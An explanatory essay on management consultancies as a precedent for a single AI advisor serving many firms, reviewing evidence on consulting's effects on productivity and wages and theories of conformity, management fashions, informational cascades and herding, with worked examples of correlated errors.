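# Management consultancies as a precedent for an AI advisor to many firms

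## How a consultancy with many clients works

Management consultancies sell advice on how to run an organisation. The best known, McKinsey & Company, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain & Company, work mainly on strategy: which businesses a company should be in, how it should organise itself and where it should spend less. According to Quartz's *Consultants rule the Earth*, Arthur D. Little founded what many regard as the first consulting firm in 1886, and James McKinsey opened his in 1926. Bruce Henderson started BCG in 1963, and BCG's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists offices in more than 100 cities.

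A consultancy with many clients is a common advisor, meaning one firm, person or system that advises many organisations, including competitors. The question of what happens when many firms take their strategy from one source is more pressing now that executives and their staff can take the problems they would bring to consultants to a language model, because a single model can advise any number of companies. Consultancies provide about a century of evidence on common advice. How much of it applies to an AI advisor (a language model that executives or their staff consult on decisions, directly or through a consultancy) depends a good deal on how consultancies work.

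### What a client buys

A client buys an engagement, which is a single paid project. Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *What Does Consulting Do?*, the first large statistical study of the trade, divide the core work into corporate strategy, reorganisation and operations, such as purchasing or supply chains. They also surveyed 37 current and former consultants, most of them senior. Of these, 59% said clients had hired them to redesign the organisation, 56% to develop a growth strategy and 41% to reduce costs. The most common answer to how clients measured success was cost savings (39%), and the next most common was that the client used no formal measure. A client without one will have trouble noticing bad advice. The sample is small and came largely through a university's alumni network and the researchers' own contacts.

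Consultancies staff projects with teams of mixed seniority. On the price list McKinsey offered US government agencies, senior partners need at least 15 years' experience, associates a master's degree, and business analysts a bachelor's. Partners sell the project and are responsible for it, while junior staff do most of the analysis. BCG had 33,500 employees in 2025, and *Boston Consulting Group wächst weltweit um sieben Prozent* puts the number of managing directors and partners at more than 2,100, or about one in 16 employees.

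Strategy consultants usually bill by the hour and invoice monthly, according to Bijnens and colleagues. Some instead charge a weekly rate for a whole team, which buyers can find hard to judge. *Improper Pricing on the McKinsey Professional Services Contract* (2019), an audit by the inspector general of the GSA, the US government's central purchasing agency, estimated that one McKinsey contract might cost the government an extra $69 million. The auditors found that an official had overestimated the weekly rates of McKinsey's competitors, which made McKinsey look cheaper than it was, MeriTalk reported. The agency later cancelled McKinsey's contracts when it could not negotiate lower prices. Federal News Network reported that the agency continued to examine team-based pricing in general.

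Many of these firms are partnerships, or companies run like partnerships, owned by their senior consultants. At BCG UK LLP, for example, members contribute capital that earns no interest, get it back only after they leave, and share the profits each year, according to its *Members' Report* for the year to March 2025. Because these firms have no outside shareholders to inform, they have little reason to publish much, and they keep their client lists private.

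Consultants work for a company's managers and report to them in private, whereas auditors examine its accounts and give an opinion that investors and lenders rely on. The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG) do both, and the resulting conflicts of interest became notorious at Enron. Bijnens and colleagues left the Big Four out of their study because, they say, audit, assurance and tax work bring in most of those firms' revenue. That may no longer be true of Deloitte. Deloitte (2026) cites an estimate that its consulting revenue was $41.6 billion in 2025, and *Deloitte Sees 5.7% Increase in Global Revenue During FY 2026* (Bramwell, 2026) puts the whole firm's revenue at $74.5 billion. These figures suggest that consulting brings in more than half, though the two periods do not quite match and the consulting figure includes a lot of technology work.

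### From one client to the next

A consultancy reuses what it learns on one engagement in the next. When a team finishes a project, it strips out the client's name and figures and keeps the method, including the questionnaire, the cost model and the set of comparison figures. The big accounting firms built libraries for this material in the 1990s and employed specialists to write it up and index it. Strategy firms relied more on people, and a partner with a new problem would phone a colleague who had seen a similar one. This difference affects how alike the resulting advice is, because a method changes a little each time it passes from person to person, while a stored document reaches every client in the same form.

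Consultancies have a financial reason to reuse their work across clients. In *Market Share Analysis*, a report for the research firm Gartner, Healey, Williams and colleagues (2019) explain that clients expect talented people, who are expensive, so a consultancy that sells only their time sees its costs rise in step with its revenue. With a digital tool, revenue can grow faster than costs, because the firm builds the tool once and uses it in many engagements. Their examples include software that recommends changes to how a manufacturer uses its equipment or how a retailer manages its stock. They found that the consultancies that had invested in such tools grew faster than the market in 2018. BCG (2026) describes a later stage of this reuse, in which it has been building its knowledge, data and working methods into "reusable, human-led agentic processes", or AI systems that carry out parts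 of a project under a consultant's direction.

A consultancy with an incentive to resell its work may still give different clients different answers. One consultant in the Belgian researchers' survey said that recommendations are often ideas that someone on the client's staff already had, and that the consultant's contribution is to present them to the decision-makers. If that is typical, much of the content comes from inside the client, and two clients of the same consultancy could easily get different advice. How much the consultancy's method shapes the answer varies from case to case and has to be studied empirically.

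### Who hires consultants, and for how long

Consultancies do not disclose their clients, so for a long time nobody outside could count them. Belgian tax law requires companies to report their annual sales to each business customer above a threshold of €250. Bijnens and colleagues used these filings for 2002 to 2023 to find every Belgian company in their data that had bought from the ten largest strategy consultancies.

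There were 918 such clients among about 287,000 firms, or roughly one in 310. Most were large: the median client had about 90 full-time workers and revenue of €38 million, compared with two or three workers and less than €600,000 for the median firm that never bought. In years when a client bought anything, the median spend was about €328,000, or 1% of payroll. (The paper's introduction gives €328,000 as the mean, but the paper's plot of the distribution shows that it is the median.) The average share of payroll is higher, about 4%, because a few firms with small payrolls raise it.

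Consultancies usually work with a client only briefly. Counting only years with at least €50,000 of spending, Bijnens and colleagues found that the median spell lasted one year, and because their data are annual, the true figure can only be shorter. They also identified 313 firms that made a first large purchase, and followed the 296 with records from four years before it to four years after. These firms spent about €600,000 in the year of the purchase, and nearly all the increase went to a single consultancy. A year later, fewer than 40% of them were still buying from any of the ten consultancies, and a year after that, about 20% were. So a client tends to get outside advice on a given problem from one consultancy, for months, and then to deal with the results on its own.

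These counts understate how much advice Belgian organisations buy. They leave out the Big Four and, among clients, banks, government bodies and most state-owned companies.

### How much of the market the leaders hold

Estimates of the industry's size vary widely because analysts disagree about what to include. *10 largest management consulting firms of the globe* reported estimates from the mid-2010s ranging from just over $100 billion to more than $230 billion. IBISWorld puts the industry at about $1.0 trillion in 2025. Healey and colleagues put it at $188 billion for 2018, including business and technology consulting, and broke that total down by supplier. The groups in the table mostly follow *New Growth in Consulting Is Emerging from an Unexpected Place*, an analysis by the market researcher TBR.

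| Firm | Group | Consulting revenue, 2018 ($bn) | Market share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Big Four | 20.5 | 10.9 |
| PwC | Big Four | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| EY | Big Four | 17.5 | 9.3 |
| KPMG | Big Four | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Accenture | IT services | 10.4 | 5.5 |
| McKinsey | Strategy | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| BCG | Strategy | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| IBM | IT services | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Bain | Strategy | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | US public sector | 2.9 | 1.6 |
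| Top ten together | | 106.5 | 56.6 |

McKinsey, BCG and Bain together held about 10% of this market, and the largest supplier held 11%. The figures are eight years old, but they illustrate that no consultancy was ever the only advisor. A company that disliked one firm's answer could pay another for a second opinion, or do without.

A consultancy's share of revenue is a poor guide to how many companies it works for, though. Deloitte claims nearly 90% of the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue, as clients for one service or another. When engagements are short and clients come and go, a firm that receives a tenth of consulting spending can still have worked for most large companies at some time.

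### Correlated influence

The worry about an advisor shared by many organisations is correlated influence. Because the influence has one source, it moves them in the same direction at once, and their errors coincide.

Suppose that n firms each face a decision, that each gets it wrong with probability p, and that the errors of any two firms have correlation r. The expected number of errors is np, whatever r is. Sharing an advisor does not by itself produce more mistakes. What changes is the spread. Each firm contributes p(1−p) to the variance, each ordered pair of firms adds a further r·p(1−p), and there are n(n−1) such pairs, so the variance of the number of errors is

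np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)r].

If ten firms each have a one-in-ten chance of error, one errs on average. If they decide independently (r = 0), the number that err has a standard deviation of 0.95, and the chance that all ten err is one in ten billion. If they all follow the same advice (r = 1), the standard deviation rises to 3 and the chance that all ten err rises to one in ten, but the chance that none errs also rises, from 35% to 90%. An industry with one advisor therefore has many good years and an occasional year in which every firm is wrong, leaving no competitor to show how a different choice would have turned out.

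Market shares give a rough idea of what r might be. Suppose each firm picks one advisor, with a probability equal to that advisor's market share, and follows the advisor's recommendation, and that advisors make mistakes independently of each other. Then r is the probability that two firms have picked the same advisor, which is the sum of the squared market shares. On the 2018 figures, r is between 0.04 and 0.05, and the standard deviation for ten firms is about 1.1, hardly more than if each firm had decided alone.

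By that calculation the consulting industry looks harmless, but the calculation assumes that advisors err independently. If rival consultancies sell the same doctrine, a general rule for running a business that an advisor applies to many clients, then r moves towards 1 however many consultancies there are, as if the ten firms had all hired the same one. We therefore learn little from the number of consultancies unless we also know how much their advice differed.

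### Three views of what the advisor does

Writers on consulting disagree about what it does to clients, and their answers fall into three broad views.

- **Consultants spread good management.** They carry methods that work to firms that lack them, so that p falls; Bijnens and colleagues read the modest productivity gains of Belgian clients in this way.
- **Consultants make firms alike.** Managers who are unsure what works copy other firms, and consultants supply the thing to copy, so that r rises whether or not p falls.
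- **Consultants serve managers and themselves.** They lend outside authority to decisions that managers already wanted, or help to move income from workers to managers and owners, so that the main question is whom the advice is for.

People who study the industry often hold more than one of these views. Bijnens and colleagues asked 70 academics and a group of consultants whether they agreed with three statements. Among the academics, 64% agreed that consultants mainly help managers push through choices they would like to make anyway, compared with 52% of the consultants. About half of the academics and 79% of the consultants agreed that consultants raise productivity. The largest gap was over whether clients usually hire consultants to cut costs and shift income away from workers, which 45% of the academics and 10% of the consultants agreed with.

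The first two views are compatible. Suppose ten firms that used to decide independently, each with a 0.1 chance of error, all start following one advisor whose chance of error is 0.05. The expected number of errors falls from one to a half, but the chance that all ten firms fail together rises from one in ten billion to one in twenty.

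## The view that consultants spread good management

Some companies produce much more than others with the same labour and capital, and Bijnens and colleagues cite research that links these gaps to how well the companies are run. Countries whose firms score higher for management practice also tend to be more productive.

Managers of a badly run company could in principle copy a well run one, but they rarely see inside other firms, and competitors have no reason to show them around. They may not even know that anything is wrong. A consultant who has seen how thirty manufacturers schedule their production lines can tell the next client which methods worked. Consultants can help in this way even if they are no cleverer than their clients, provided they have seen more firms and can pass on what they saw in the few months an engagement lasts. If they can, a common advisor lowers p, each client's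 chance of error.

### Trials in India and Mexico

The cleanest test is to choose at random which firms receive consultants, so that firms with and without them differ only by chance. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) did this in *Does Management Matter?*, giving free consulting on management practices to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and comparing them with a control group. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year because the plants improved quality, worked more efficiently and held less inventory. Within three years, the advised firms had also opened more plants.

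Bloom and colleagues concluded that lack of information was the main reason the firms had not adopted these profitable practices on their own. In an earlier draft with the same title, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) added that many of the firms had not known that the practices existed or what they could achieve. Competition was also too weak to drive badly run firms out of business quickly.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time, but they were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread between plants within a firm, but few had spread to other firms. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view, since it suggests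 that even very profitable methods stay within a firm for years unless somebody takes them to another.

The Indian trial covered only 20 plants in one industry, and a single international consultancy gave all the advice. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, tested consulting on a wider range of much smaller businesses in the Mexican state of Puebla. The average firm in their trial had 14 employees, against about 270 in India. The researchers offered subsidised consulting to 150 firms chosen at random from 432 applicants. Nine local consultancies did the work, spending four hours a week with each firm for a year. The state paid 70% to 90% of the full cost of nearly $12,000 per firm.

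Only 80 of the 150 firms took up the offer. Most of the others said they could no longer afford even their part of the fee. The firms that accepted were larger and more productive to begin with, so Bruhn and colleagues compared all 150 with the 282 that had received no offer. That keeps the comparison random but dilutes the measured effect, because nearly half of the firms counted as treated never met a consultant.

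After a year, the firms with an offer were more productive by about a fifth of a standard deviation, or roughly 27%. Only 250 firms supplied the figures needed for this estimate, and the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about zero to about 70%. Return on assets rose by a similar amount in standard deviations, though that result did not hold up in every check. Sales and employment did not change detectably.

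The long-run figures are more striking. Using social security records, Bruhn and colleagues compared 2010 to 2014 with 2005 and 2006. Average employment grew by 5.7 more workers at firms offered consulting than in the control group, or 57% of the control group's later average. They put the extra growth in the wage bill, measured in the same way, at 72%. The gap in levels was smaller, at about 14 employees against 10, because the firms offered consulting started with fewer. These estimates call for caution, partly because the Mexican authorities released only group averages. The regression therefore rests on 14 data points (two groups in seven years) and does not account for the wide variation among firms within each group. In 2013 the 89 firms in the records that had been offered consulting had an average of 16.7 employees, with a standard deviation of 90. One firm with about 850 employees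 and 88 firms averaging seven would produce both figures, and those 88 would then be smaller on average than the control firms, which averaged ten. When Bruhn and colleagues compared the two groups' employment year by year, allowing for this variation, they found no statistically significant difference in any year. Some firms may also have registered more of their existing workers instead of hiring new ones.

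Bruhn and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Karlan, Knight and Udry (2015) in which one-to-one consulting harmed very small businesses at first and made no difference in the long run. They also cite Giorcelli's work on Italian managers who visited American companies in the 1950s under the Marshall Plan. Those managers' firms improved slowly, and the gains were still growing 15 years later. Managers can evidently learn good practice without a consultancy if they get to see how others work.

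### How the Belgian study measured the effect

None of these trials involved a strategy consultancy's typical client, a large company in a rich country paying full price. The best evidence on such clients is the Belgian study, which identifies consultancies' clients from tax filings and matches them to their annual accounts.

Bijnens and colleagues first had to decide when a consulting project began. They say that a firm has a consulting event in year t if its spending c on the ten consultancies meets two conditions:

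c(t) ≥ 3 × the average of c over the previous three years, and c(t) ≥ €50,000.

Three times the average of three years is their total, so the firm must spend at least as much in one year as in the previous three combined. The sample includes only each firm's first such event and excludes firms with fewer than ten full-time workers. These are the 296 firms whose purchases fell so quickly after the first year.

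They then had to estimate what would have happened to these firms without consultants. Ordinary Belgian companies are a poor comparison, because clients are much larger and were often already growing faster. The researchers therefore built a synthetic control group, a weighted average of firms that never bought from any of the ten consultancies. For each event year and each of five broad sectors, an algorithm chose the weights so that the control group's average moved in parallel with the clients' average in the years before the event, though the levels could differ. The estimated effect is the change at the clients after the event minus the change in the control group. For example, if productivity grew by 6% at the clients and 2.4% in the control group, the effect would be 3.6%.

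### What changed at the clients

The table gives the main results from Bijnens and colleagues, averaged over the year of the event and the four years after it. The 3.6% for value added per worker is the average gap over those five years, not annual growth. The ranges are the estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per worker | +5.8% | 1.1 to 10.5 |
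| Value added per worker | +3.6% | 0.1 to 7.1 |
| Total factor productivity | +0.6% | −1.9 to 3.1 |
| Revenue | +1.3% | −5.8 to 8.4 |
| Employment | −2.4% | −6.9 to 2.1 |
| Average wage | +2.7% | 1.5 to 3.9 |
| Profit margin | −0.7 points | −1.7 to 0.3 |
| Labour's share of revenue | −0.6 points | −1.8 to 0.6 |
| Temporary agency workers' share of hours | −0.6 points | −1.0 to −0.2 |

Clients produced more per worker, and the gain grew over time, as one would expect if a reorganisation has drawbacks at first and benefits later. But the lower end of the estimated range for the gain in value added per worker is barely above zero. Employment seems to have fallen a little, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change or a small rise. Dismissals rose slightly, but total departures did not. Clients had no net loss of sites.

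The finding on total factor productivity fits this view least well. Total factor productivity measures output relative to all inputs, including capital and bought-in goods and services, and better management ought to raise it. The estimated average effect was 0.6%, which is close to nothing, though the data are also compatible with a gain of 3%. A firm can raise output per worker without managing anything better, for instance by buying in services that its own staff used to provide, and the clients' spending on outside services did rise, even excluding the consultants' fees.

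Bijnens and colleagues think the average combines different effects on different clients. When they split the firms at the median, those that had been smaller, less productive or less profitable gained more, and also had higher point estimates for total factor productivity. Among the larger firms, revenue if anything fell. Weak firms often recover without help, which could produce the same pattern, so the researchers repeated the analysis after sorting the firms by their position four years before the event instead of one. The results hardly changed. The view predicts that the firms with the furthest to catch up will gain most.

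The Belgian gains may be much smaller than those in India and Mexico partly because the large Belgian companies that hire strategy consultants mostly have sound accounts and stock control already, so a consultant can offer them only marginal improvements. The comparison is loose, since the three studies measured productivity differently and only the Indian and Mexican trials assigned firms at random.

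The researchers also wrote to 305 academics and 181 consultants, describing the research design and asking them to predict the effects. About a quarter of the academics and a fifth of the consultants replied. Both groups were broadly right about the direction of the effects. The consultants expected much larger gains in revenue and total factor productivity than the data showed. The academics expected more dismissals than occurred and little or no rise in wages.

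In their July 2025 abstract, Bijnens and colleagues described their findings as "validating" the view that consulting enhances productivity. By August they had softened this to "more consistent with" that view. The later wording fits the results better, because the gain in output per worker is only just distinguishable from zero and the average gain in total factor productivity is not distinguishable from zero.

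### Do consultants lower wages?

Bijnens and colleagues found that average wages rose by 2.7% after a consulting event, the most precise of the main estimates, and that profit margins slipped if anything. These results do not fit the view that consultants usually raise profits at the expense of the workforce, which many people hold, including nearly half of the academics in the Belgian survey. If that view were right, wages and labour's share of income should fall, and profits should probably rise. Wages rose by similar amounts at large and small clients and at productive and unproductive ones, so the average does not seem to conceal a group of firms where consulting led to large pay cuts.

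The researchers also reported no decline in the share of value added that goes to workers. This share equals the average wage divided by value added per worker, so if wages rise by 2.7% and value added per worker by 3.6%, it falls by about 0.9%. A fall of that size, from 60% to 59.5% for example, is well within the margin of error.

But the average wage can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a client has 1,000 employees who earn €50,000 on average, and it lets go of 24 who earn €30,000, which matches the 2.4% cut estimated in the table. The average wage of the remaining employees is about €50,490, or 1% higher, although nobody's pay has changed. In this invented example, the departures account for over a third of the measured rise. A client may also have replaced some of those who left with better qualified people.

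There is some reason to suspect this happened. According to Bijnens and colleagues, other studies suggest that about a tenth of a firm's productivity gain usually reaches its workers' pay, in which case wages would have risen by less than 0.4% here. The Belgian estimates imply that three quarters of the gain reached pay. But the proportion of white-collar workers hardly moved, so any change in the mix of staff must have been mostly within the broad staff categories used in company accounts. Researchers would have to follow individual workers, including those dismissed, to settle the question.

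The figures are also little guide to executive pay, because Belgian companies typically pay their top managers as independent contractors, through separate management companies. Executive pay therefore cannot be what pushed up the average wage. But if consultants helped executives to pay themselves more, the money would probably be recorded as a bought-in service and not in the wage bill. The Belgian data are thus stronger evidence against a transfer from workers to owners than against a transfer to managers.

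*Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2022) examines how managers' business education affects wages and labour's share in the United States and Denmark. It is the closest research to the claim about consultants, but it concerns people who run a company and decide its pay from year to year. Consultants make recommendations and leave, usually within a year. Even a large effect of business degrees on wages would not show that consulting projects have one.

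### Were the consultants responsible?

Belgian firms chose whether and when to hire consultants. A new chief executive, for example, may arrive with plans to reorganise, bring in consultants to help, and make changes that he or she would have made anyway. Productivity would then rise, and the researchers would credit the consultants. Bijnens and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates probably mix the effect of consulting with the effect of whatever led the firm to buy it, and they had no data on changes of chief executive.

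Researchers who compare two groups over time usually look for this problem by checking whether the groups moved in parallel before the event. If they did, it is more plausible that they would have continued to do so without the event. That check is useless here because the algorithm chose the weights to make the earlier paths match. For the same reason, the method cannot show whether clients had done badly just before they hired consultants and might have recovered without help. When the researchers left some of the earlier years out of the matching, they found signs that clients were already on a different path in some respects.

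A better comparison group might be companies a consultancy turned away for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a conflict of interest with an existing client, but no systematic records of such refusals exist.

The choice of firms adds further uncertainty. The analysis includes only companies that survived for four years after the event, so any client that collapsed soon after taking advice is missing. (In a separate, cruder comparison, clients were more likely to survive than other firms.) The analysis also leaves out banks and most public bodies. The few very large organisations that employ consultants every year are missing too, because their spending never jumps suddenly. The list of suppliers omits the Big Four, so a firm in the control group, which never bought from the ten strategy consultancies, may well have bought advice from Deloitte or PwC. To that extent the study compares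 one kind of consulting with another, and may understate the effect of consulting compared with no advice at all.

Given these problems, Bijnens and colleagues declined to calculate a return on the clients' spending. The Irish Times' *Are consultants really an utter waste of time and money?*, a column reprinted from the Financial Times, judged the findings interesting but not glowing enough to endorse the business model. Still, the findings make it hard to argue that strategy consulting is usually worthless or harmful to the firms that buy it.

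### Likeness between clients and losses to rivals

Even if the Belgian estimates are exactly right and consultants raise their clients' output per worker by 3.6%, we still don't know whether the clients became more alike. The estimate is an average over 296 firms, and each firm might have fixed a different problem, leaving their errors largely independent. If they all adopted the same reorganisation instead, nobody would notice until it failed that r, the correlation between their errors, had risen sharply.

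Firms that started behind gained the most. *A First Look at the Value of Consultants* (2025), a summary from Princeton's school of public affairs, suggests that consulting may therefore help close gaps between companies. But two firms can become equally productive by different methods, so the performance gap can narrow without their decisions converging.

The trials give limited evidence of how similar the advice was from firm to firm. In India, the consultancy taught a specific set of practices, so the treated plants must have become more alike in those respects as well as more productive. In Mexico, the consultants tailored their advice, and Bruhn and colleagues stress how much it varied. Yet of the eight firms they studied in detail, six had written a mission and vision statement with their consultant, and five had worked on accounting and record keeping. There is little danger in many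 firms keeping good books. It would be riskier for them all to bet on the same markets growing, but none of these studies followed such decisions.

The Belgian method also cannot separate a client's gain from the effect of its consulting on rivals, because it measures the client's gain minus any change the consulting causes in the control firms. If the control firms are unaffected, the estimate of 3.6% is the client's own gain. If the client gained 1.8% by taking profitable business from control firms of the same size, and they lost 1.8% as a result, the estimate would still be 3.6%, although the industry as a whole had gained nothing. If the control firms gained by copying the client's improvements, the study would understate the benefit.

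The control firms came from sectors as broad as "services", so most of them probably did not compete with the clients. This makes it less likely that rivals' losses inflated the estimate, but any such losses would have fallen mostly on firms that carried little weight in the comparison. Finding them would require identifying each client's actual competitors and tracking how they performed after the client hired consultants.

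Testing whether consultants make firms more alike requires a different comparison, between pairs of clients. If they do, two companies that hired the same consultancy should become more similar afterwards than two that hired different ones, for instance in how they divide their spending between staff and outside services. If rival consultancies give the same advice, that comparison would miss the effect, and researchers would also have to compare pairs of clients with pairs of non-clients. The Belgian tax filings record which consultancy served which company, so a researcher with access to them could attempt both comparisons.

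## The view that consultants make firms alike

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell published the classic statement of this view, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, in 1983. They wanted to know why organisations in the same field grow more alike over time, a process they called isomorphism. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, reports that their article became the most cited in the history of the *American Sociological Review*.

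DiMaggio and Powell identified three pressures that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from outside authorities such as regulators. Normative pressure comes from shared standards of good practice that professionals carry from job to job. Under mimetic pressure, organisations that are unsure what works copy others that seem successful.

Uncertainty encourages copying because a manager can see that a rival is doing well but usually can't tell which of its practices is responsible. Adopting the visible ones is quicker than trying them one at a time, which would take years. According to *Metamimesis* (Arthur 2025), a study of consultants in American higher education, organisations are also more likely to give in to pressure to conform when money is short, they deal regularly with the state or they have few models to choose from.

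DiMaggio and Powell observed that large organisations choose from a small set of major consulting firms. They compared these firms to Johnny Appleseed, who planted apple trees across the American frontier, because they spread "a few organizational models throughout the land". If consultancies do spread only a few models, market shares give much too low a figure for r, the correlation between clients' errors. Suppose the consultancies together sell only three equally popular models, and each model is right or wrong for everyone who adopts it. Two clients then share a model a third of the time, so r is about 0.33 instead of the 0.05 estimated from market shares. For ten firms that each have a one-in-ten chance of error, the standard deviation of the number that err rises from 1.1 to 1.9.

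DiMaggio and Powell had watched consultants at work at WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut its funding. WNET had many small, autonomous departments, and the consultants proposed a more top-down organisation. Harrison writes that this made the station look like any other broadcaster. But the station was also anxious not to upset its critics in Washington, and its staff, like those of other broadcasters, moved between employers. All three pressures pushed WNET towards resembling other broadcasters, so we can't tell how much the consultants contributed.

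### Fashions in management

Isomorphism explains why organisations converge on a practice, but not why many later abandon it together. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, set out to explain both. He defined a management fashion as a fairly short-lived collective belief that a technique is at the forefront of rational management progress. Consultants, management gurus, business journalists and business schools spread these beliefs.

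In this theory, owners, employees and other interested parties expect managers to be rational (to use the most efficient means to important ends) and progressive (to keep adopting better methods). Often nobody can say which means are most efficient, so managers protect themselves by using techniques that other people believe to be efficient and new. No technique seems new for long, so demand for replacements is steady.

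Suppliers compete to meet that demand. They create many techniques, select those they think managers will want, make a case for them and publicise it. A supplier that is late looks out of date. Abrahamson's account of this competition also suggests that rival consultancies might sell much the same thing at the same time because they are all trying to guess what the same managers want.

Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a regular meeting at which workers discuss how to improve the product. The number of articles about quality circles grew rapidly in the early 1980s, began to fall after 1983 and was back to its original level by 1986. Companies' use of them followed a similar course. Abrahamson cites one estimate that 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982, and a survey indicating that more than 80% of these adopters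 had dropped them by 1987.

Abrahamson pointed out that a technique can rise and fall in popularity without being a fashion. A government might require it and then withdraw the requirement, or the problem it solved might go away. In an earlier article, from 1991, he had argued that a technique should be called a fashion only when suppliers of management ideas cause the rise and fall. He also thought that managers adopt fashionable techniques partly to learn how to deal with real economic changes. On this reading, companies tried quality circles, found them disappointing and stopped. Each company would have acted reasonably, but several hundred large companies ran the experiment at once, when they might have learned nearly as much if a few dozen had run it and the rest had watched.

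The history of employee share ownership is harder to explain as learning, because the number of articles about it rose and fell three times between 1914 and 1986. Either the circumstances that made it useful kept returning, or each generation of managers had forgotten what the previous one had learned.

*A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature for the Digital Age* (Abrahamson and Piazza, 2020) notes that social media and constant internet access have transformed how managers look for new practices and how those practices spread.

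### Copying as a sensible inference

Managers in Abrahamson's theory care about appearances, but economists have shown that firms can converge, sometimes on the wrong choice, even if every manager cares only about being right. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, called this an informational cascade. It begins when someone who has seen others' choices would be right to copy them regardless of his or her own evidence.

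Suppose companies decide one after another whether to adopt a new structure, which is equally likely to be good for all of them or bad for all of them. Each company runs its own study, which gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the studies are independent. Each company can see what earlier companies decided but not what their studies found.

- Company A follows its own study.
- Company B does the same as A if its study agrees with A's decision. If its study disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and B tosses a coin.
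- Company C sees that A and B both adopted the structure. A's study must have been favourable and B's probably was. Even if C's own study is unfavourable, the chance that the structure is good is still about 57%, so C adopts it.
- Company D knows that C would have adopted the structure in any case. C's decision therefore tells D nothing, and D is in the same position as C was. So is every company after D.

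If A and B make different choices, their evidence cancels out and C is in the same position A was in. But the chance that no cascade has begun after ten companies is only about 0.04%.

When the structure is in fact good, the first two companies both adopt it with probability 0.595, both reject it with probability 0.195 and split with probability 0.21. The chance that a wrong cascade eventually forms is therefore 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or about 25%. In general, if each study is right with probability q, the chance is

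(1 − q)(2 − q) / [2(1 − q + q²)].

The table compares this with the chance of error for a company that relies on its own study and for a group of 11 companies that share their studies and follow the majority.

| Accuracy of each study | One company alone is wrong | A cascade is wrong | Majority of 11 pooled studies is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
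| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

A company that joins a cascade is slightly less likely to be wrong than if it had decided alone. But when it is wrong, so is everyone else in the cascade. The number of followers also doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is. If a thousand companies have adopted the structure, the chance that it is good is only about 75%, because they all rely on A's and B's studies.

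There is some evidence that professionals behave like this. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research, mentions experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information.

### What a common advisor passes on

According to the review, people may settle on the wrong choice if they can see only what others did. If they can also see the evidence others had, they eventually settle on the right one, because the shared evidence keeps growing. Everyone ends up behaving alike in both cases, but the difference between them matters a great deal for consultants.

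A consultancy could produce either result. If it uses what it learned from each client's figures to advise the next, it does what the 11 companies in the table do, and its clients become both more alike and more often right. It contributes to a cascade if it tells each client only that leading companies have already adopted the structure. Consultancies probably do some of both. They keep cost models and comparison figures, which contain real evidence. But engagements are short, and a team that leaves after a few months knows what the client decided but may never find out how well it worked.

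A well-informed leader can also make things worse. In what Bikhchandani and colleagues call the fashion leader case of the model, the first company to decide has better information than the others, perhaps because it hired a famous consultancy. If its study is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second company should copy the first regardless of its own study, and so should all the rest. They are then all wrong together 29% of the time. If the first company's study is right only 69% of the time, the second company follows its own study, later companies have more information, and their chance of settling on the wrong choice falls to about 20%. This is an extreme result from a simple model in which everyone knows exactly how accurate everyone else is, but it gives a reason to worry about deferring to an advisor who is only slightly better than the client's own staff.

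Cascades are fragile because so little evidence supports them. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a single piece of public information, even one weaker than a company's own study, can be enough to make companies consult their own evidence again. A sudden loss of faith in quality circles is the kind of reversal their model predicts. They also calculated that if studies are 75% accurate, about 81% of cascades are right, and that this rises to 98% if public information of the same quality comes out on average ten times per thousand decisions. Consultancies publish little about how their advice turned out, so their clients seldom get such information from them.

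### Safety in numbers

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, offered a different explanation. In their model, managers copy each other's investments to protect their reputations, ignoring their own information. This is bad for society but makes sense for the manager, who is blamed less for a mistake that others made too.

Suppose that half of all managers are able. Able managers all see the same evidence, which is right 70% of the time. The others guess, and are right half the time. An employer assumes that two managers each acted on their own evidence, and sees the first make a bad investment. If the second avoided the mistake, the chance that the first is able drops from 50% to 20%, because two able managers would have agreed. If the second made the same mistake, the chance rises slightly to 53%, because agreement is a sign of ability and here more than makes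 up for being wrong. A manager who privately doubts the popular choice therefore has a strong reason to go along with it.

In this example, the difference in blame depends on able managers seeing the same evidence, and Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required something similar. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on their article, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding in Scharfstein and Stein's model does not require this, except in special cases. A manager who wants to look competent has reason to choose whatever seems likely to be right, and earlier managers' choices affect what seems likely. So reputational herding may be more widespread than Scharfstein and Stein's argument implied.

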